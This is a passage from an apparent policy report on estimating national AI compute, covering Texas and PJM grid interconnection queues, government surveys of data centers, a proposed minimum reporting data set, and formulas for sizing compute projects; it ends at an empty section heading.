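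The halving of "interconnection process time" promised in PJM's headline applies only to the studies. If a site needs a transformer that arrives three years after the study ends, shortening the study from two years to one reduces the total wait from five years to four. If the site needs a transmission line that takes seven years after the study, the wait falls from nine years to eight.

Some large customers doubt that the plan would save any time. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argued on December 1 that it would slow both new power plants and new customers. Miller (2026) calls the combined process a "mega queue" in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*. The association's members want connections quickly, so it has no obvious reason to oppose a plan that would speed them up, though its members may dislike having to commit money earlier.

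Grid operators have been reforming how they connect power plants for several years, but in June 2026 the industry group Advanced Energy United found no evidence yet that they were processing requests faster, according to *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026). The same could happen with data centers, so until some have gone through the new process, a planner in PJM's region should treat the one-year study as a target and keep using the utilities' current estimates for the total wait.

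## What connection queues reveal about future capacity

Developers ask for a grid connection years before a satellite can photograph their buildings, but the total power requested in an interconnection queue can be far too high to use as a forecast of a country's future computing capacity. In Texas, large customers have asked for more than five times as much power as the state's main grid has ever delivered at once, and less than 1 percent of the requested load is operating.

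### The Texas queue

The Texas Tribune (2025), citing data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, reported that connection requests from large loads had risen from 56 GW to 205 GW in just over a year. By June 2026, ERCOT (2026) was tracking more than 438 GW of requests. In August, Governor Greg Abbott put the total at about 474 GW, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). The figure for 2022 comes from *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* by lli-radar, a website that compiles ERCOT's presentation slides.

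| Date | Requests (GW) | Multiple of the record peak (85.5 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | 0.4 |
| Second half of 2024 | 56 | 0.7 |
| October 2025 | 205 | 2.4 |
| June 2026 | 438 | 5.1 |
| August 2026 | 474 | 5.5 |

Data centers accounted for over 70 percent of the Texas requests in October 2025 and nearly 89 percent, or about 390 GW, in June 2026. That is more than the roughly 370 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for all the world's AI data centers in 2031. Some of the Texas sites would do computing other than AI, but most of the requested capacity still can't represent real projects.

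ERCOT's recent demand forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production within six years. Cobler (2026), in *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close*, reports that ERCOT itself considers these forecasts wrong because so many data centers have applied prematurely.

### Why queues overstate demand

Some data centers appear in the queues several times. A developer that wants one 500 MW site but applies in five places adds 2,500 MW of requests for 500 MW of demand. Utility Dive reports that experts believe a substantial part of the Texas queue may be speculative or duplicative. The exact share is hard to establish because developers hide their plans behind shell companies and nondisclosure agreements, as *Why it’s so hard to find information about Texas data centers* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026) describes. Two applications for the same project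 can come from companies with unrelated names.

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires developers to disclose similar connection requests elsewhere in the state, according to Compute Law Blog's *Texas retail power and PUCT rules for AI data centers*. The requirement doesn't cover requests in other states, such as Ohio.

Applying is also cheap. According to Compute Law Blog, the law sets a minimum fee of $100,000 for the first study. The Carnegie estimate in the previous section puts the cost of a one-year delay at about $550 million for a 100 MW data center. If an early application has even a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing that delay, it is worth $110,000, which is more than the minimum fee. It can therefore make sense for developers to apply for sites they will probably never build.

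Sites that open may draw less power than they requested. In March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW of large loads to take power but observed 3,883 MW operating, or 43 percent, according to lli-radar. Many of those sites were probably still adding computers, so the final share should be higher.

New data centers take years to reach full load after they connect. In August 2026 ERCOT had 17 large loads, mostly data centers, due to connect later that year. Their combined demand would peak at 6.6 GW after about five years. If their demand grew evenly, they would draw about 1.3 GW after one year, a fifth of what a planner would expect from the queue.

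### What queues leave out

The total excludes sites below 75 MW, ERCOT's threshold for a large load. In April 2026, ERCOT knew of about 157 medium-sized data centers and cryptocurrency sites that together would need almost 8.8 GW. That is about 2% of the 438 GW of requests, but more than twice the large load operating in March.

Data centers that generate all their own electricity and have no grid connection generally don't go through ERCOT's process (ERCOT, 2026). They may still have to register with the Public Utility Commission of Texas, so a planner could look for them there. The error is subtler for sites that generate only part of their power. A 500 MW data center with 300 MW of its own generation might need only 200 MW from the grid, so a planner who adds up grid capacity would miss most of its demand.

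The largest omission from a connection queue can be the requests that developers have not yet filed. The Texas queue in late 2024 contained at most an eighth of the megawatts that ERCOT was tracking in June 2026. The typical wait in the United States is about four years, so a developer that applies in 2027 could be running a data center in 2031. Today's queue is therefore a poor guide to capacity in the early 2030s, even if none of its requests are speculative.

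### Batch Zero

ERCOT's new process studies requests in groups to find out which ones the grid can serve. The first group is called Batch Zero, and ERCOT sorts its applicants into three classes:

- Base load: projects that earlier studies have already covered, most of which keep the capacity from that work.
- Studied load: projects that are partway through the old process. They may get all the power they requested, part of it, or nothing until a later batch.
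- Excluded load: projects that must wait for a later batch. Applications for the next one open in summer 2027.

ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026) describes full simulations of the grid in 2028, 2030 and 2032, and more limited ones for the years between. Engineers will check whether the grid stays reliable when power plants or transformers fail and when a large load suddenly disconnects. The study should produce an allocation in megawatts for each project in each year. These allocations will be a much better basis for a forecast than the queue total because the grid's capacity limits them, although a developer can still leave its allocation unused.

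Under an early proposal, ERCOT would have delivered the results by January 29, 2027, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process*. The deadline later became April 9, and in August ERCOT said it would miss that date too.

Estimates of the batch's size differ widely. In June, the data company Enverus expected 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW to qualify and another 62 totaling 37 GW to wait (Haubert, 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). A month later, the Houston utility CenterPoint expected 14 GW to be eligible in its territory alone (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). If both were right, less than 8 GW would be left for the rest of the state, including Dallas. CenterPoint had a reason to be optimistic, since it was presenting its earnings to investors. But about 300 data centers were in the process by August, so Enverus's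 estimate looks low unless ERCOT rejects most of them.

### The 2026 audit

On August 3, Abbott ordered ERCOT to verify proposed data centers before they could advance further toward a connection. According to the law firm Pillsbury, projects of at least 75 MW must prove they are eligible for Batch Zero, and computing sites of at least 25 MW that have not yet received power must answer questions about their effects on the state and their neighbors.

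According to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), Governor Abbott asked about public subsidies, ownership, water use and noise. He also asked for each site's annual and peak electricity consumption, and the developer's progress in building or buying on-site generation.

ERCOT wrote separate eligibility questionnaires for different classes of project. The developer and the utility must both swear to their answers and list every document they relied on, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration*. Pillsbury advised developers to have evidence of site control (a legal right to use the land), financial backing, power supply and expected load.

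Some evidence that a planned data center will be built is much stronger than the rest. In a March survey about the design of Batch Zero, ERCOT (2026) asked whether eligibility should depend on steps such as signing a connection agreement, finishing engineering designs, buying transformers or starting construction. A developer that has bought transformers loses far more by abandoning a project than one that has only leased land.

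Few results are available so far. On September 3 ERCOT told utilities which projects had a conditional place in Batch Zero. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) lists the possible conditions, such as passing verification or correcting technical models, but gives no total in megawatts. ERCOT aimed to file a full report by December 10.

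The public may not learn much about individual projects. *Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are being* (Skinner, 2026) reports that by December 3, developers of only six of the 433 projects in the survey had agreed to let ERCOT publish their information. After developers raised security concerns, ERCOT decided to publish each consenting project's county instead of its coordinates, and extended the deadline for consent to December 15. Serious developers also have reasons to keep their plans from competitors and local opponents, so the low number doesn't show that the other 427 projects are speculative.

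The audit also burdens real projects. The 17 loads due to connect in late 2026 had needed only final approval, but now had to go through verification as well. According to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026), the research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion.

### Deposits and site control

Developers in Batch Zero will also have to post financial security and prove site control by a deadline that ERCOT originally planned for June 2027. Matt Boms, who heads a Texas energy business group, told KERA News (*As data centers flock to Texas, ERCOT tries to decide which projects*, 2026) that a financial commitment is meant to make developers guarantee that they intend to do business in the state. The developer IREN supports the batch process because it should let the most likely projects go ahead, but it objected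 in its *PGRR Comments* (2026) that the March draft had no method for allocating megawatts.

Such rules can remove the wrong applicants. Suppose they require a refundable deposit of $50,000 per MW. A 500 MW project must put up $25 million, which costs $2 million a year at 8 percent interest. A hyperscaler can keep five alternative sites of this size in the queue for $10 million a year, which is trivial compared with the cost of a delay. A start-up with one genuine site may be unable to raise the $25 million.

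If developers lost the deposit when they withdrew, the hyperscaler would lose $100 million by abandoning four of its five sites, a much stronger deterrent to duplicate requests. The start-up would still have to raise the money for its deposit. Proving site control costs less, so requiring it would screen out fewer requests. Under a proposed state rule, an option to buy or lease the land would be enough to prove site control.

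Strict entry rules may also drive away real projects. Sites outside Batch Zero could wait years, and some may leave the state, according to E&E News' *Texas grid plan sets up data center scramble*. Arushi Sharma Frank, an adviser to Emerald AI, asked why the developers of those sites wouldn't build elsewhere. If the Texas queue shrinks in 2027, planners will need to know how many of the projects that dropped out were real.

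### A formula for expected capacity

A planner can turn a queue into a forecast by treating each stage separately:

Expected capacity = sum over all stages of (requested megawatts × probability of completion × share of the request used)

The probability and the share must refer to the same date. The table applies the formula to a made-up queue of 100 GW over a five-year horizon. Each of the last three columns gives an assumed completion rate and the resulting capacity.

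| Stage | Requested | Share used | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application only | 60 GW | 50% | 1%: 0.3 GW | 5%: 1.5 GW | 15%: 4.5 GW |
| Under study | 25 GW | 50% | 10%: 1.3 GW | 20%: 2.5 GW | 40%: 5.0 GW |
| Signed agreement and deposit | 10 GW | 60% | 50%: 3.0 GW | 70%: 4.2 GW | 85%: 5.1 GW |
| Under construction | 5 GW | 80% | 80%: 3.2 GW | 90%: 3.6 GW | 95%: 3.8 GW |
| **Total** | **100 GW** | | **7.8 GW** | **11.8 GW** | **18.4 GW** |

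In the middle case, the two later stages account for 15 percent of the requests but two thirds of the expected capacity. About three quarters of the difference between the low and high totals comes from the two early stages. A ministry would therefore improve its forecast most by finding out which early applications are serious.

The share of requested power that sites actually use affects the total about as much as the completion rates do. In the middle case, developers complete sites that requested 19.5 GW. Those sites could draw all of that, but they would draw only 8.4 GW if they used 43 percent of their requests, as the approved loads in Texas do.

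The completion rate for connection requests already accounts for duplicate requests. If a developer files five requests for one data center, at most one of the five can succeed. An analyst who first removes the four duplicates therefore needs to use a higher completion rate for the remaining request.

Completion rates should be calculated from older groups of requests. lli-radar divides the 3.9 GW operating in Texas by the whole queue and gets 0.9 percent, but most of those requests were less than two years old and could hardly have been running yet. Dividing by the 38 GW in the 2022 queue gives 10 percent. That is the most of the 2022 queue that could have been operating by March 2026, since some of the operating load may come from later requests. Ten percent of today's 474 GW queue would be 47 GW, more than half the state's record peak demand. The true figure could be much lower if recent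 requests are more speculative than those of 2022.

Power converts to computing capacity in the same way as for a single building. If every site were an AI data center with a PUE of 1.2 and Nvidia's GB200 chips, 11.8 GW would power about 12 million H100e, and the full 100 GW would power about 100 million.

### Reliability and late forecasts

Planners can't ignore the queue, because too little generation is also dangerous. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, warned in November 2026 that rising demand, partly from data centers, could strain supplies in extreme winter weather. According to Skinner, NERC expected enough electricity under normal conditions but saw a risk of shortages in some regions, particularly the South, during widespread extreme cold.

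A warning about one winter mostly concerns load already connected, so it is not evidence that the Texas requests are real. Planners need a long-term forecast that separates likely projects from the rest. ERCOT officials said in August that the audit could delay their long-term load forecast and reliability assessment. Texas would then be planning for longer with forecasts that ERCOT considers wrong.

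## What governments have collected and what data they would need

Governments could replace much of the guesswork in outside estimates by asking operators what is in their data centers. Officials in Europe and the United States have begun asking operators questions, mostly about electricity and water, but most operators have not answered. China publishes a national total for computing power, but the number formats make it hard to interpret.

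### Cloud zones and chip tiers

The OECD avoids the problem of unanswered surveys by looking at what cloud companies offer for rent. These companies divide their services into geographic regions, and each region into one or more "availability zones", which may contain several data centers. The OECD uses software to query the public interfaces of seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and China's Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. It finds out which machines are for rent in each zone and records their chip models.

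It sorts the chip models into four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train AI models, tier 2 chips can adapt a finished model with some further training, tier 3 chips can only run a finished model, and tier 4 chips are not useful for AI. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip, and a country's result is the number and share of its zones in each tier.

The method shows which chips customers can rent in a country but not how many there are, as the OECD acknowledges. A zone with eight H100s gets the same tier as a zone with 50,000. Tier 1 also includes both the A100 from 2020 and the B200, which has roughly eight times the A100's rated speed. If a cloud company opens a second zone and moves half its chips there, the country's count doubles although its computing power stays the same.

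In a 2023 pilot, the OECD found 187 cloud regions belonging to six providers in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had cloud chips suitable for training, four more had chips suitable only for running models, and the other 21 members had neither. Some of those 21 may have had supercomputers or private clusters, which the OECD left out because their owners often publish little about them. The pilot counted regions and the newer version counts zones, so comparing their totals does not measure growth.

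A minister can use the zone count to find out whether a start-up can rent training chips at home, and it needs no new law. But the count is a poor measure of the size of the stock. In the imaginary country with several totals, the American company's campus would appear as one or more tier 1 zones whether it held 100,000 H100e or 100. If Oracle or CoreWeave ran the campus, it would not appear at all, because the OECD has not yet added those companies.

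### The EU's database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report annually to a European Commission database. About 770 sites, or 36 percent of those eligible, reported in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Commission's analysis covered power usage effectiveness (PUE), water use, waste heat reuse and renewable energy.

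The database also includes an indicator of server capacity, but it relies on benchmarks for ordinary processors (Dietrich, 2025, *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*). For a server with eight AI chips, it would therefore count only the ordinary processors. Operators have to report the indicator only for equipment installed after June 6, 2024, and the EU had not defined how to measure it. The colocation company Equinix told its tenants to report performance per watt, although the rules call for performance, and the two kinds of figures can't be meaningfully added together.

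Governments were partly responsible for the low response. At the end of January 2025, three countries had not named the official who starts the reporting process, so operators there could not report. Twenty-one had not passed the necessary national laws, and of the six that had, only two could punish companies for failing to report.

According to Dietrich, several hyperscalers also refused to file their own data or give it to their colocation landlords, and they told landlords not to report on any building where they were the only tenant. The hyperscalers cited confidentiality. The Commission had promised to keep site data secret, but the Netherlands had passed a law requiring publication and had posted all its forms online.

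The refusals make the 36 percent figure worse than it looks, because the missing sites probably include many of the biggest. They also make the headline finding that renewables supply 87 percent of EU data centers' energy less reliable, because it covers only the sites that answered. If those sites used half of all the energy and the others got 50 percent of theirs from renewables, the true figure would be about 69 percent.

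The latest analysis the European Commission lists still covers this first round. The Commission planned to include a new assessment of the reported data and a rating scheme in a package due in the second quarter of 2026. Coverage may have improved as more countries passed their laws, but Dietrich expected the second round to be incomplete too.

### American energy surveys

The United States has no official count of how much energy its data centers use. The main estimate, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), comes from a government laboratory but uses input data from three commercial research firms. The government can't use compliance filings instead, because no binding energy standards apply specifically to the operation of private data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

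In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, began collecting some of the missing data. It identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on topics including electricity use, cooling and "server metrics" for at least one site (EIA, 2026). It has not yet published how many companies responded.

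These pilots could not have produced a regional total. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) explained that participation was voluntary, that each site would get only some of the questions and that the results would not be official statistics. The agency ran the pilots to learn which questions companies can answer. It planned a second set in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a mandatory survey.

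On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. The agency expects about 1,400 respondents and plans to begin in 2027 with data for 2026 (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

It is still unclear whether the survey will ask about AI chips. According to Voltgrid News, the official notice doesn't list the questions and describes the subject only as energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". Chip counts could fit that description, but so could floor space and cooling type. The notice also doesn't specify whether companies will have to answer. The comment period is a good time to request a question about chips, because changing an established form takes longer.

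On December 1, Congress also passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which requires the agency to add computing sites to Form 861, its survey of electricity suppliers, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) explains that utilities would have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately. The agency could then compare those sales with the purchases that data centers report on Form EIA-872. If utilities in one state sold data centers 40 terawatt-hours and the sites that answered Form EIA-872 had bought only 30, most of the other 10 would have gone to small sites and companies that hadn't replied.

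### Two surveys in Texas

Texas has asked its data centers about water in two surveys, which news reports sometimes confuse. The Texas Water Development Board runs a compulsory annual survey, and it also ran a voluntary one with the Public Utility Commission. *Texas asked data centers to report their water use* (Hunt, 2026) reported in June that 17 percent of the state's 341 data centers had answered the compulsory survey. By late August, after reminders and direct messages, 30 percent had answered, according to Inside Climate News' *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*.

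The voluntary survey did about as well. Martinez (2026) reported in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* that the commission asked about electricity demand and on-site power as well as water. At first, 28 companies with 92 facilities responded. The agencies reopened the survey for ten days in July and ended up with 155 responses, about three quarters of them from data centers.

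The legal duty to answer the survey made little difference because nobody enforced it. Ignoring the survey is a misdemeanor, but the water board can't prosecute, so a local prosecutor would have to choose to bring a case. Officials also had no master list of contacts. Inside Climate News reports that they could not tell whether operators were ignoring the survey or had never received it.

The response rate alone understates the board's progress. In 2024 the board sent about 70 surveys to data centers and got 18 answers, according to KSST Radio's *Data Center Water Use in Texas Remains Unclear Amid Limited Reporting* (2025). The next round produced about 100 answers, but the rate stayed between a quarter and a third because the list of data centers grew almost as fast as the number of answers.

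The board fills the gaps with municipal water sales, earlier records and commercial databases (Texas Public Radio, *Most data centers won't share data about water use with Texas lawmakers*, 2026). This works fairly well for water because nearly all the sites that answered buy it from public systems that keep their own records. For AI chips, the closest equivalents are customs declarations and electricity accounts.

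### China's totals in two number formats

Chinese officials put the country's computing power at 280 exaFLOP/s (280 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) at the end of 2024, including 90 exaFLOP/s of "intelligent" computing, the official term for AI compute. In August 2025 the industry ministry put intelligent computing at 788 exaFLOP/s as of the end of June. On these figures, China's AI compute appears to have grown almost ninefold in six months.

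Most of the increase comes from a change of units. The first set of figures is in 32-bit operations and the second is in 16-bit operations, which AI chips perform much faster. Nvidia rates the A100 at 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second and 312 trillion 16-bit ones, a ratio of 16. For the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, the ratio is about 3.4. Depending on the mix of chips, the 90 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2024 could equal anything from about 300 to 1,440 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit operations. The official figures are therefore consistent with rapid growth, and in principle even with a decline.

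The later figure is still useful on its own. At the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, it converts to:

788 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 800,000 H100s

Since H100e uses 8-bit speed, chips without a fast 8-bit mode count for half as much. The total would be about 400,000 H100e if none of China's AI chips had this mode and about 800,000 if all of them did, so the true figure is probably in between. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists 110,000 Chinese H100e. Scaling this up for the paper's coverage of 10 to 20 percent gives 550,000 to 1.1 million in March 2025. The ranges overlap, so the official total is at least plausible.

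A ministry can avoid this confusion by collecting the number of chips of each model. Anyone can then calculate the total in whichever format they need.

### Why surveys miss the chips

In a colocation building, the landlord knows how much power each tenant draws but usually not what the tenant's servers contain. The EU made data centers responsible for reporting, so landlords had to get the information from their tenants. According to Dietrich, several large tenants refused contract clauses requiring them to provide it, and some wrongly believed that only the landlord had to comply. One frustrated operator considered sending its tenants a general letter and hoping that nobody would reply.

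Dietrich proposes that companies that operate servers report them directly to the authorities, under an anonymous identifier, if the servers draw more than about 100 to 250 kW. The same rule seems right for AI chips. A company could run about 120 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on 250 kW, so the rule would cover nearly every cluster large enough to matter for national policy.

Those companies are also hard to find, because business statistics usually classify a company by its main activity. A cloud company with many AI chips may share an industry code with one that hosts ordinary websites, and a bank with an AI cluster is still classified as a bank. If a ministry surveys every company with a data-processing code, it will reach many firms with no AI chips and miss some that have thousands. Landlords' tenant lists, importers' names in customs declarations and grid companies' customer accounts are better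 starting points.

Any size threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. A company with 1.8 MW of servers could avoid a 1 MW threshold by describing them as two 0.9 MW data centers. The American proposal partly prevents this by treating buildings that share power and cooling as one facility, according to 商傳媒. An operator could still build separate power and cooling systems, but for a site this small that would usually cost far more than filling in the form.

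Registries with higher thresholds can miss more compute. The grid operator PJM plans a registry of new customers with at least 50 MW of peak demand, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026). With GB200 chips and a PUE of 1.2, a site just below that limit could hold about 50,000 H100e. The limit is reasonable for a registry meant to protect the grid, but a country could have several such sites and none would be listed.

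Even if every data center responded, an energy survey would not show how much AI compute each one has. Suppose a data center reports that it used 700 gigawatt-hours in a year, an average of 80 MW. If that is the usual 60 to 80 percent of its maximum and its PUE is 1.2, it has 83 to 111 MW of IT power. That is enough for anywhere from about 40,000 H100e (83 MW of Huawei's chips) to about 138,000 (111 MW of Nvidia's latest). If the servers do ordinary computing, the total is close to zero. Adding one question about chip models would remove most of this uncertainty.

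Response rates can also mislead, because a survey's usefulness depends on the share of computing power it covers. In a country with ten campuses of 15,000 H100e each and 90 small sites of 500 H100e each, a survey answered only by the ten campuses would have a response rate of 10 percent but cover 77 percent of the computing power. If 36 small sites and no campuses answered, the response rate would be 36 percent, the same as the EU's, but the survey would cover only 9 percent. A ministry with limited staff should pursue the largest operators first.

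### The minimum data set

Eight items would be enough to calculate all the national totals discussed so far, along with the wait for power.

| Item | Source | Legal power needed | Frequency | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips by model, and how many are running | The company that operates the servers | Compulsory statistics that cover tenants and foreign companies | Quarterly for the largest sites, yearly for the rest | Customs declarations; the site's IT power |
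| Location | The building's owner | Compulsory registration of data centers | When a site opens, expands or closes | Satellite images; electricity accounts |
| Owner of the chips and its ultimate parent | The operator | Access to leases and ownership registers | Yearly, and after a sale | Importer's name in customs records; company accounts |
| Operator | The building's owner, from its tenant list | Power to override secrecy clauses in leases | Yearly, and when a tenant changes | The operator's own filing |
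| Main users, as shares of chip-hours by country and sector | The operator, from its bills | Confidential access to commercial records | Yearly | Large customers' answers in business surveys |
| IT power, PUE and electricity use | The building's owner | Energy statistics law | Yearly | Utility meter readings |
| Security status | An approved independent assessor | Power to inspect, and a scheme for approving assessors | Every two years, and after major changes | Attack tests; incident reports |
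| Connection milestones | The grid company | A condition of its license | Within a month of each milestone | The developer's own dates; satellite images of construction |

Tenants report chips and landlords report power, so the ministry can check each filing against the other for mistakes. Suppose a landlord reports that its building has 20 MW of IT power. One tenant reports 5,000 GB200s, which need about 10.5 MW. Another reports 3,000 H100s, which need about 4.3 MW, and a third reports 3 MW of ordinary servers. The remaining 2.2 MW could easily be spare capacity. If the tenant with the H100s had not replied, the gap would have been 6.5 MW, enough for at most about 3,100 GB200s, or 7,900 H100e. The ministry would have this upper limit and a good reason to call the tenant, though it would not know the true figure of 3,000 H100e.

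The largest sites should report their chips every quarter because annual figures go out of date quickly. If a country's stock grows 2.6 times per year, like the world's, and its statisticians take a year to publish, a country reported to have 100,000 H100 equivalents would have about 260,000 by the time the figure came out. Quarterly reports from small sites would add too little accuracy to justify the paperwork.

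The item on users covers only data centers inside the country. A ministry can't require a foreign operator to report how many chips a domestic drug company rents at a site abroad, but it can ask the drug company. Asking a few hundred large companies and universities how much they spend on renting AI chips in the cloud would probably reveal most of the compute that a country rents from abroad.

To calculate how long grid connections take, a ministry needs the date of each milestone from the request to full power, and of any withdrawal. PJM's registry will track each new customer's location, service area and whether it has its own power supply, according to Aton. Those facts help the operator decide whose power to cut in a shortage, but nobody could calculate a waiting time from them. The US Energy Department has argued for similar tracking, telling federal regulators that continuously recording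 whether projects enter service, or are delayed, reduced or canceled, would help charge the right customers for new power plants (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

A legal duty to report will achieve little unless companies lose something by ignoring it. Texas senators discussed making operators answer the water survey before they can connect to a water supply, according to Inside Climate News. The ERCOT audit already applies this pressure, since developers must answer it to advance toward a grid connection. The pressure is much weaker on data centers that are already running. A fine that grows each month the operator delays is likely to work better there than a criminal charge that prosecutors don't want to bring.

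### Publication, secrecy and cost

The case for publishing this data is that many people outside the ministry have to plan around data centers. *Information is Power* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that without reliable data, grid operators have to make cautious assumptions that raise customers' bills. Researchers also have to piece together basic facts from incomplete information. Estimates of the electricity needed to answer one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

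Companies object that competitors could use the data and that a public list of sites would help attackers. The strength of these objections depends on the item. There is little reason to keep a large campus's location and approximate size secret, because the campus is hard to hide and outsiders can already estimate its power from satellite images. There is more reason to protect the exact number of chips, the names of customers and the results of security inspections. A rival could use the chip count and customer names to judge a company's plans, and a thief could use the inspection results to find weaknesses.

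Leaving out some details doesn't always hide a data center's location. The US government's ENERGY STAR program publishes a list of 314 certified data centers and gives only the state where each one is located, "to respect security concerns". But the list also includes each facility's name, and one of the names, "1201 Comstock St", is a street address.

Publishing only totals protects companies better. The US energy agency plans to do this with the results of Form EIA-872, under a law that protects confidential statistics, according to Voltgrid News. But in a small country, a total can reveal a single company's figure. In the imaginary country, the total of 170,000 H100e is made up of two campuses and a state supercomputer whose size is public. If different companies run the campuses, each can find the other's figure by subtracting its own chips and the supercomputer's from the total. The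 ministry could instead publish a range, such as 150,000 to 200,000, or wait a year before publishing the total. Either would make the figure less useful to planners, but with the stock growing this fast, a range would be more useful than a year-old total.

Confidential filing lets officials use the exact numbers without publishing them. The ministry can also give approved researchers access under security rules, and EIA has already drawn up procedures for this. The main weakness is that companies have to believe their filings will stay secret. The Commission had assured European operators of secrecy, but they then saw the Dutch forms online. A government that wants honest answers about chips should put the limits on publication in the same law that makes reporting compulsory, and should not loosen them after companies have filed.

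Confidentiality alone probably won't persuade everyone. The executive director of the Texas utility commission told senators that many operators worry about confidentiality, but one senator replied that companies asking for a public resource can't also expect to keep their use of it private (Inside Climate News). That argument is strong for water and grid capacity but weaker for chips a company bought with its own money, so a ministry may have to offer more secrecy for chip counts than for electricity.

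Reporting costs companies little. The US agency expects Form EIA-872 to take 12,200 hours in total, or about nine hours and $830 per response. A data center with only 1 MW of GB200 chips has about 480 of them, which cost roughly $18 million. Counting chips by model would add some work, but operators already need an inventory of their servers, at least for accounting and insurance.

The government's own costs are harder to estimate. It does not have to start collecting all eight items at once. Most of the expense is in the security assessments, which require expert inspectors and hired attackers. A ministry with little money could assess only the few sites where it expects valuable models or sensitive data, and record "not assessed" for the rest. Collecting chip counts, IT power and connection dates requires only forms, a good list of addresses and staff to call the companies that don't reply.

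## Using the numbers in industrial policy

A ministry that knows its country's stock of AI compute, how fast the world's stock is growing and how long a new data center must wait for power can work out how large a project to order today. The right size depends heavily on the wait, because other countries keep building in the meantime.

### Combining the three numbers

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100e, which draw 100 MW of IT power, and wants to keep its share of the world's compute. The country is imaginary and the inputs are illustrative. The world's stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, and compute per watt improves 1.4 times per year. If g is the world's yearly growth, e the yearly improvement in efficiency and t the wait in years:

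Compute needed = present stock × gᵗ

Power needed = present power × (g ÷ e)ᵗ

After a two-year wait, the country needs 9 times its present stock (3²), or 900,000 H100e, and about 4.6 times its present power, or 460 MW. After five years it needs 243 times the stock (3⁵), or 24.3 million H100e, and 45 times the power, or 4.5 GW. These totals include the old chips, so if those still run, the new order is 8 times the present stock after two years and 242 times after five.

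The five-year result is a calculation, not a forecast. If the world's 30 GW at the start of 2026 grew 45-fold, it would reach about 1,360 GW, but Europe 2031 puts the upper limit on what chipmakers could supply by 2031 at 870 GW. It forecasts about 370 GW, which would mean 12-fold growth in power and 66-fold growth in compute over five years. The country would then need 1.2 GW to keep its share, rather than 4.5 GW.

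The next table varies one input at a time. Each cell lists compute first, then power, both as multiples of what the ministry believes it has today.

| Input changed | Two-year wait | Five-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 and 4.6 | 243 and 45 |
| World grows 2.5 times per year | 6.3 and 3.2 | 98 and 18 |
| World grows 2 times per year | 4 and 2.0 | 32 and 6.0 |
| Compute per watt improves 1.3 times per year | 9 and 5.3 | 243 and 65 |
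| Compute per watt improves 1.5 times per year | 9 and 4.0 | 243 and 32 |
| Power arrives a year late | 27 and 9.8 | 729 and 97 |
| True stock is 20 percent larger | 10.8 and 5.5 | 292 and 54 |

Misjudging the wait for a power connection by one year changes the estimate of compute needed by a factor of 3, however long the wait is. Assuming that compute grows 3 times per year when the true rate is 2.5 adds an error of 1.2 times for each year of waiting, which takes six years to reach a factor of 3. For estimates of power, the two errors are equally large after about four years. An error in the current stock of compute doesn't compound. A ministry facing a short wait should therefore check the connection date first. If the wait is long, the growth rate matters as much or more, especially if growth might fall to 2 times per year.

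The most likely mistake in measuring the wait is using the wrong milestone. For the hypothetical 200 MW project described earlier, the formula gives a compute multiple of 3.6 if the wait ends with the utility's studies, 81 if it ends with the first power and 292 if it ends with full power.

The ministry should order the grid connection now and most of the chips later. If it bought all the chips at the start of a two-year wait for power, 900,000 H100e would need 900 MW. Chips bought two years later would be more efficient and would need 460 MW for the same computing power. The early chips would also lose value in storage. A dollar buys about 30 percent more compute each year, so the same computing power would cost about 40 percent less after two years.

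The formula does not show whether a country should want to keep its share. The argument for keeping it has four premises: domestic compute brings benefits, the market will supply too little of it, power connections are the constraint on supply, and a government can speed them up at an acceptable cost.

### Does domestic compute bring benefits?

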